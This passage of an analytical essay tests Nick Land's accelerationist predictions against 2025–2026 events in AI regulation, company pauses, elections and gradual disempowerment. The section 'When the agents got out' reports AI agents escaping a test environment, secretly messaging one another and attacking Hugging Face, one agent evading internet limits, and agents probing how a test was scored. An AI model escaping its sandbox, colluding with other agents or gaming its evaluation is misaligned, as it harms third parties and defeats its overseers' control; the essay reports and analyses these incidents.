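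Left critics disagree about whether they face a single enemy. Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor's *End Times Fascism* (2026) groups together Christian millenarians, nationalist politicians, technology billionaires and fossil-fuel companies. In his review of the book, *The Machine No Longer Needs a Master* (2026), the novelist Will Self argues that Klein and Taylor mistake a loose convergence for a single ideology with a single will. His criticism also applies to articles that lump Land, Yarvin, Thiel and Musk together.

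### Religious critics

Flynn's demons come from a Christian reading of AI that has many adherents in America, but those adherents disagree about what to fear. Thiel has identified the Antichrist with a world state that would regulate and stop new technologies. Believers can therefore cite Revelation as a reason to fear either AI or its regulators.

Science and Culture Today, an American site that defends the belief that human beings are exceptional, responded in June 2026 to Lê's essay on Land. Its article traces accelerationism to the ideas that living things are elaborate machines and that death ends everything, which lead people to conclude that the machines that extinguish us will be better than we are. The first two ideas are common among scientists, but the conclusion does not follow from them, because someone can think that humans are biological machines and still prefer them to any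 other kind. Land is also a strange example of a materialist, given what he told Sobchak about spirits. The article also presents the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a longtime accelerationist, although he expects people to merge with their machines and live indefinitely.

Muhammad (2025), writing from an Islamic institute in Berkeley, responded to the Carlson episode within days in *Nick Land, Accelerationism, and Techno-Occultism*. He describes Land as believing that society cannot be reformed, only "rebooted through collapse". This fits the violent extremists who use the word "accelerationism", but not Land, who rejected chaos as a programme in 2017 and whose theory leaves no human society to reboot.

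The religious tradition has a stronger argument than these articles make. The Vatican's document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), holds that a person's worth does not depend on skills or cognitive achievements, because it comes from being made in the image of God. If so, a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a newborn would have no better claim to the future than the newborn has. This answers successionists directly, though only believers will accept the premise. Singer reaches a similar conclusion about intelligence on secular grounds, by starting from the capacity to suffer.

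### Politics as friction

Zheng Ge, a legal scholar in Shanghai, discusses Land in Huxiu's *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), an interview about Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026 for anyone to download and run. After its release, American AI shares lost about $470 billion in three days, and some officials and executives called for restrictions on Chinese models.

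Zheng thinks American accelerationists, neoreactionaries and effective altruists share underlying assumptions, though they oppose each other in public. In his view, all three see technology as an autonomous force and politics as something that slows it down, and they treat the time that democratic discussion takes as a delay to avoid. He also sees in all three a secular version of old beliefs about the end of the world, with a small elite making the decisions.

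He distinguishes Land from his imitators, saying that they see acceleration as a means to prosperity, while for Land its purpose is humanity's exit. This slightly overstates Land's position. Land's purpose is the growth of intelligence, and he sees the loss of humanity as a sacrifice to that end, if he sees it as a sacrifice at all.

Zheng's best evidence about the imitators is a remark by Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI before joining OpenAI. Ball called freely downloadable models "inherently decelerationist", because they cut the profits that leading laboratories would spend on their next systems, and was surprised that self-described accelerationists welcomed them. Zheng thinks this shows that Ball wants to speed up the return on capital rather than the spread of knowledge. Zheng also cites the American researcher Nathan Lambert, who answered that open models slow down the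 laboratories' profits and speed up the use of AI everywhere else. Land's theory does not help to decide between Ball and Lambert, because it treats technology and the profits that pay for it as one process.

The charge of treating politics as friction fits neoreactionaries exactly, Silicon Valley's accelerationists fairly well, and effective altruists badly. Many effective altruists campaign for laws on AI, and in 2024 a group linked to Hendrycks's center co-sponsored a California safety bill that the legislature passed but the governor vetoed. Zheng could answer that experts can use a law to keep others out, and he does argue that compulsory safety tests protect large companies from small ones. He also accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "selective deceleration", meaning deceleration that always applies to someone else. Yet by Zheng's own account, Amodei proposed testing every model before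 release, which would include Anthropic's.

Zheng directs his criticism at Americans. Land, who lived in Shanghai for years, would say that China has removed more of the friction than America has. Sobchak quotes him describing China's mixture of communism and capitalism as "the greatest political engine of social and economic development the world has ever known".

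## Has AI development in fact outrun politics?

Land rarely commits himself to dates, and the one series of dates he published ended in 2012. But his theory implies four things that people can check against the events of 2025 and 2026: companies that hold back will lose to those that don't, governments will act too late to matter, techno-capital can do without governments, and humans will lose control of the machines.

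A laboratory that stops work for two weeks does not refute Land, because it may start again. A pause is evidence against him if it hurts the company and continues after rivals have moved ahead. So is a law that changes what companies do. An escaped AI supports him only if people cannot recapture it.

### Do companies that hold back lose?

Anthropic supplied the best evidence for Land in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models grow more powerful, and in earlier versions the company pledged to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. The version that took effect on 24 February omits this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic campaigns for stricter regulation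 of its own industry, so if competition can weaken its commitments, it can probably weaken any other company's.

The condition about a lead makes commercial sense. A company four months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for nearly four months and still be in front, whereas a company that is level falls behind at once. But companies are most tempted to skip safety checks when the race is close, and then none of them has enough of a lead to pause without falling behind.

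OpenAI behaved differently that summer. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it too suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got round the limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of a much wider pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within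 its authorised scope.

Shelving a new model is expensive, and OpenAI did it in the same two weeks that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. This is the clearest evidence against Land's prediction, though OpenAI stayed in the market. It had begun selling GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor, on 3 September, six days after restarting its big training run.

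OpenAI was also reacting to failures in its own systems. Competition can favour that kind of restraint, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its orders. A company has reason to act on such failures without waiting for its rivals, just as a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes. It is less clear that the market would reward a company for holding back a model that worked as intended, when the danger was remote or fell on everybody.

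Amodei made a more ambitious proposal in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which a company can accept on its own. According to the news agency ANI, Altman promised to match that commitment and Musk posted "Dario is right". Three days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security.

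Amodei's essay accepts Land's premise about competition but draws the opposite conclusion, that the competitors need an agreement. They are better placed to make one than Alexander's thousand fish farmers, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. But some of those companies are Chinese, and in the Huxiu interview Zheng cites Lambert's estimate that Chinese models are three to five months behind American ones. An American agreement to stop for longer than that would give away the lead unless China joined. By early November 2026, neither the companies nor the two governments had announced a common limit on the pace of development.

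### Can governments act in time?

The European Union has the widest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, fine the companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover and, as a last resort, order a model off the market. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, in a draft that did not mention general-purpose models. More than five years passed between the draft and enforcement, which is slow even by EU standards. But legislators added rules for general-purpose models while they were still negotiating the Act.

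Europe has retreated on other AI rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

In the United States, the states have passed most of the AI laws. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy in August 2025, a few weeks after Land predicted that many people would use AI for that purpose. These laws arrived fairly quickly, but their penalties are light. California can fine a developer at most a million dollars per violation, less than a hundredth of what one political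 fund has raised from AI investors and executives.

The federal government has put more effort into blocking state AI laws than into passing its own. Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026) recounts how Senator Ted Cruz tried to block state AI rules through the 2025 budget, and how resistance from both parties defeated him. Trump then issued an order, which a later president can cancel, directing the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

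On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee them. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court; Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported the same day that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

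Trump's refusal is itself a political decision, even if all this looks like politics giving way. Voters elected him, he could have decided otherwise, and his successor may. Land's theory requires governments to be unable to act, not just unwilling. Land might reply that rivalry with China leaves an American president no real choice. But on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, so the rivalry leaves them some room to act.

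Export controls show how far a willing state can influence AI development. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Less than four years later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook every closed American model in one public ranking of coding ability on the day it came out. According to Huxiu, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training its model on the answers of American ones. If he is right, distillation partly made up for the restricted chips. The controls may have kept China a few months behind, but they have not stopped it from developing competitive models.

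Voters acted faster than legislators. In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) counted 41 local measures on data centres in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and voters backed restrictions in all but one. Other trackers count as many as 46. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can lift the ban. The industry's only victory came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas after calling for an immediate moratorium on data centres, though this is so far only a promise by the governor-elect.

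Local bans have had little practical effect. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 of them have delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects 38 gigawatts to come into service by 2027. A company that one town turns away can build in another, which is what Land means by exit. Four Ohio towns banned only data centres above 25 megawatts, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest projects face delays. Moving is harder when a whole state bans construction, so a Texas moratorium would be a much better test of whether politics can constrain AI development than bans in another hundred towns.

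Governments may also hesitate because they believe, as Land does, that they can't change the course of AI. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared a text by Yudkowsky's institute, Andreessen's manifesto and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies the present harms of AI. They argue that people who fear AI, people who celebrate it and some of its left-wing critics all tend to present its course as settled, which narrows the range of policies anyone considers. They also cite a study of official strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. A government that believes it can't change the outcome won't try, and the result will then seem to confirm its belief. But one text per group is thin evidence, and two of the three texts fit the argument badly. DAIR imagines communities refusing harmful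 systems, and Andreessen quotes Deutsch on the openness of the future.

None of this tells us whether governments will still have time to act once AI systems improve themselves. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, worked out what would have to happen for them to run out. Let A stand for an AI system's ability and Ȧ for the rate at which it grows. Many models assume

Ȧ = kAʳ,

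and if r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date, as in Land's schedule for 2012. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, shows that this depends on the choice of formula. If Ȧ = A log A, growth is faster than any exponential, but it never reaches such a date.

He also points out that each round of improvement takes time. An AI's ability can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero. If building and testing a new model always takes at least a month, there are at most twelve rounds a year, however large each improvement is. A month is a short time for a parliament, but an inspector who already has the power to stop the next round could act within it. Ord lists compulsory pauses and monthly speed limits among the restraints that governments or companies could impose.

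### What the industry needs from the state

A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. Its owner needs planning permission, a grid connection and, if it burns gas on site, an air pollution permit. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from xAI's facility and the lack of public oversight.

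The chips depend on governments as well. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, so American developers rely on tariff decisions and on peace in the Taiwan Strait. In April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence for a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia wrote off 4.5 billion dollars. That August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its Chinese revenue from the chip in return for licences. Governments are also customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each.

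A state that grants every permit is hardly steering AI development, and Land could fairly describe these officials as helping to accelerate it. But the same officials can also refuse permits, and the industry's political spending suggests that its owners know this.

Leading the Future, which Andreessen's firm helped to start in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) described its aim as a single national approach to AI that would replace state rules. The network planned advertisements about jobs or immigration that often would not mention AI. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the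 largest donors. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts the total at $125 million. A rival group, Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards and has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The money spent against Bores may have helped to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

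Leading the Future then grew cautious. It had claimed primary victories in four states, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). But a week before the general election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Committees linked to Leading the Future did take a risk in South Carolina, where they spent 4.8 million dollars on a Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. Over the whole cycle, Stan reports, AI groups spent 79 million dollars on 68 congressional seats. Leading the Future has just over 20 million dollars left. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

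Musk spent far more, 474 million dollars, on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates friendly to AI. A campaign group quoted by Mother Jones estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent residents by about 100 to 1 on the local measures, yet they lost nearly all of them. The estimate comes from the industry's opponents. Voters also often turn against a president's party at midterms, but 56 per cent of voters in an NBC exit poll cited by Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey has since told technology executives to expect a great many subpoenas.

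If techno-capital did not depend on politics, its richest supporters would have little reason to spend so much money on it. If they had won, critics could have made the serious charge that money had captured politics, but that differs from Land's claim that politics is obsolete, since there would then be no reason to pay to capture it.

### When the agents got out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Some of them left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

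The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not work out until the 20th, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

Companies and politicians responded in the usual ways. OpenAI contained the agents, changed its safety rules and let METR and another outside group examine what had happened, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. Zheng told Huxiu that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, several commercial models refused to handle such dangerous material. Safeguards meant to stop attackers had unexpectedly hindered the victim, so Hugging Face's staff used a freely downloadable Chinese model on their own computers instead.

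The incident bears out part of Land's forecast. The agents acted together without authorisation, and their makers found out late. The events of 20 September suggest that OpenAI had not removed the cause. But the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and people were able to stop them, so they were still parasites in the sense used in Land's "CyberGothic".

The agents' apparent motive fits Land's theory less well. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was being scored, which looks more like a narrow goal left over from training than a will to become more intelligent. One incident can't show what goals a far more capable system would have, and investigators can misread an agent's reasons, but here the evidence leans towards Bostrom's view.

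### Losing control without an escape

People could also lose control even if every machine did as it was told. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies, states and cultures keep serving people tolerably well. Part of the answer is that people act deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The rest is that companies and governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so have a reason to look after people. This protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without human labour.

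Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a girl's schooling and later collects $300,000 in tax on her wages. It would fund the schooling even if it cared nothing for children. If machines do all the work and she never earns a wage, her schooling only costs the government money, and the funding lasts only as long as voters can insist on it.

Rulers can stop needing people's consent in the same way. In February 1917 the Tsar ordered soldiers to put down the crowds in Petrograd, but the soldiers joined them, and he abdicated within days. A ruler with automated police would not have to worry about the police joining a revolt.

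The nearest existing case is what political scientists call a rentier state, which lives on oil or minerals and depends less on its citizens' taxes. Many such states treat their people badly. Norway does not, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and Norwegians still work and pay high taxes. Its history gives reason to hope that institutions already in place when the money arrives can last, but it cannot show what happens when a state needs neither workers nor taxpayers.

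Kulveit and his colleagues expect that as people lose influence in one area, they will lose it in others. A company that profits without workers can lobby for rules that help it replace more workers, and people without wages have less to spend on opposing it. An organisation that keeps people in charge on principle will tend to lose to one that doesn't. In the end people might be unable to influence anything important, or even to feed themselves.

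Land's argument shares little with that of Kulveit and colleagues beyond the premise about competition. He treats markets and technology as a single process, while they describe separate systems that affect one another. His argument requires that process to produce an intelligence beyond our own, but theirs requires only machines that do people's jobs well and cheaply.

The largest difference is that Land thinks control fails because events leave politicians too little time to decide. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* would hold even if change were slow, because a state that took fifty years to stop needing its citizens could debate every step and still end up indifferent to them. A steady pace of AI progress is therefore a problem for Land's argument but not for this one.

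In Land's account techno-capital dissolves the state, while in the other the state may grow stronger because machines supply it with money and force. Politics then continues among those who control the machines, if anyone does. To prevent this, Kulveit and his colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, taxing the income that machines earn, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and using AI to help citizens follow what their government is doing.

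Competition may undermine these remedies too, because a country that taxes its machines heavily may fall behind one that does not. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi thinks the danger is real and admits he knows of no good solution.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, blame an economy that aims at endless growth, and expect AI systems built within it to acquire the same aim. They propose capping resource use, so that cheaper computing doesn't lead people to use more of it, and designing systems to seek enough instead of the maximum. Such a cap would act like a thermostat, and it would restrain techno-capital if every large economy adopted it. A country that adopted it alone would again face competition from rivals that had not.

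In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, rejects the picture of a society that slides towards disaster without resisting. He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who are losing work and influence notice it, argue about what it means and organise. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through. The votes against data centres three months after the paper appeared in August 2026 are the kind of reaction he had in mind.

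But the people who voted in November still had jobs and paid taxes that their governments needed. Kulveit and his colleagues can accept that people will resist and ask whether they will do so while they still have something to withhold. Jedlička doesn't promise that resistance would end well, either. His "social singularity" is a rupture in society that the expectation of superintelligence causes before any such machine exists, and he thinks it could involve serious conflict.

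AI systems might also help people defend themselves. If every citizen had one that reliably served her interests, it could warn her early that her government was ceasing to depend on her, and help her find allies. That would make timely resistance more likely. But a warning would not restore her power to strike or withhold taxes, and governments and large companies would have more and better AI systems than she did.

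### Land's predictions and the record

| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition defeats restraint | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause; rivals kept releasing models while OpenAI held back | OpenAI halted training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; several companies delayed risky work | Partly right. Companies do stop after accidents, but none has shown that it would stay stopped while a rival overtook it |
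| States cannot act in time | The EU took over five years to reach enforcement; the White House accord is voluntary; local bans have delayed only 2.3 gigawatts | EU powers over general-purpose models, state laws, chip controls and local votes | Not established. Governments have been slow and often unwilling, which does not make them unable |
| The process does not need politics | Companies can move from a hostile town to a friendly one | They need permits, electricity, export licences and public contracts, and spent heavily on elections | Wrong so far |
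| The machines slip out of control | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and another agent evaded its limits in September | People contained the agents, which depended on their makers' computers | Right about brief lapses; no evidence yet of a lasting escape |
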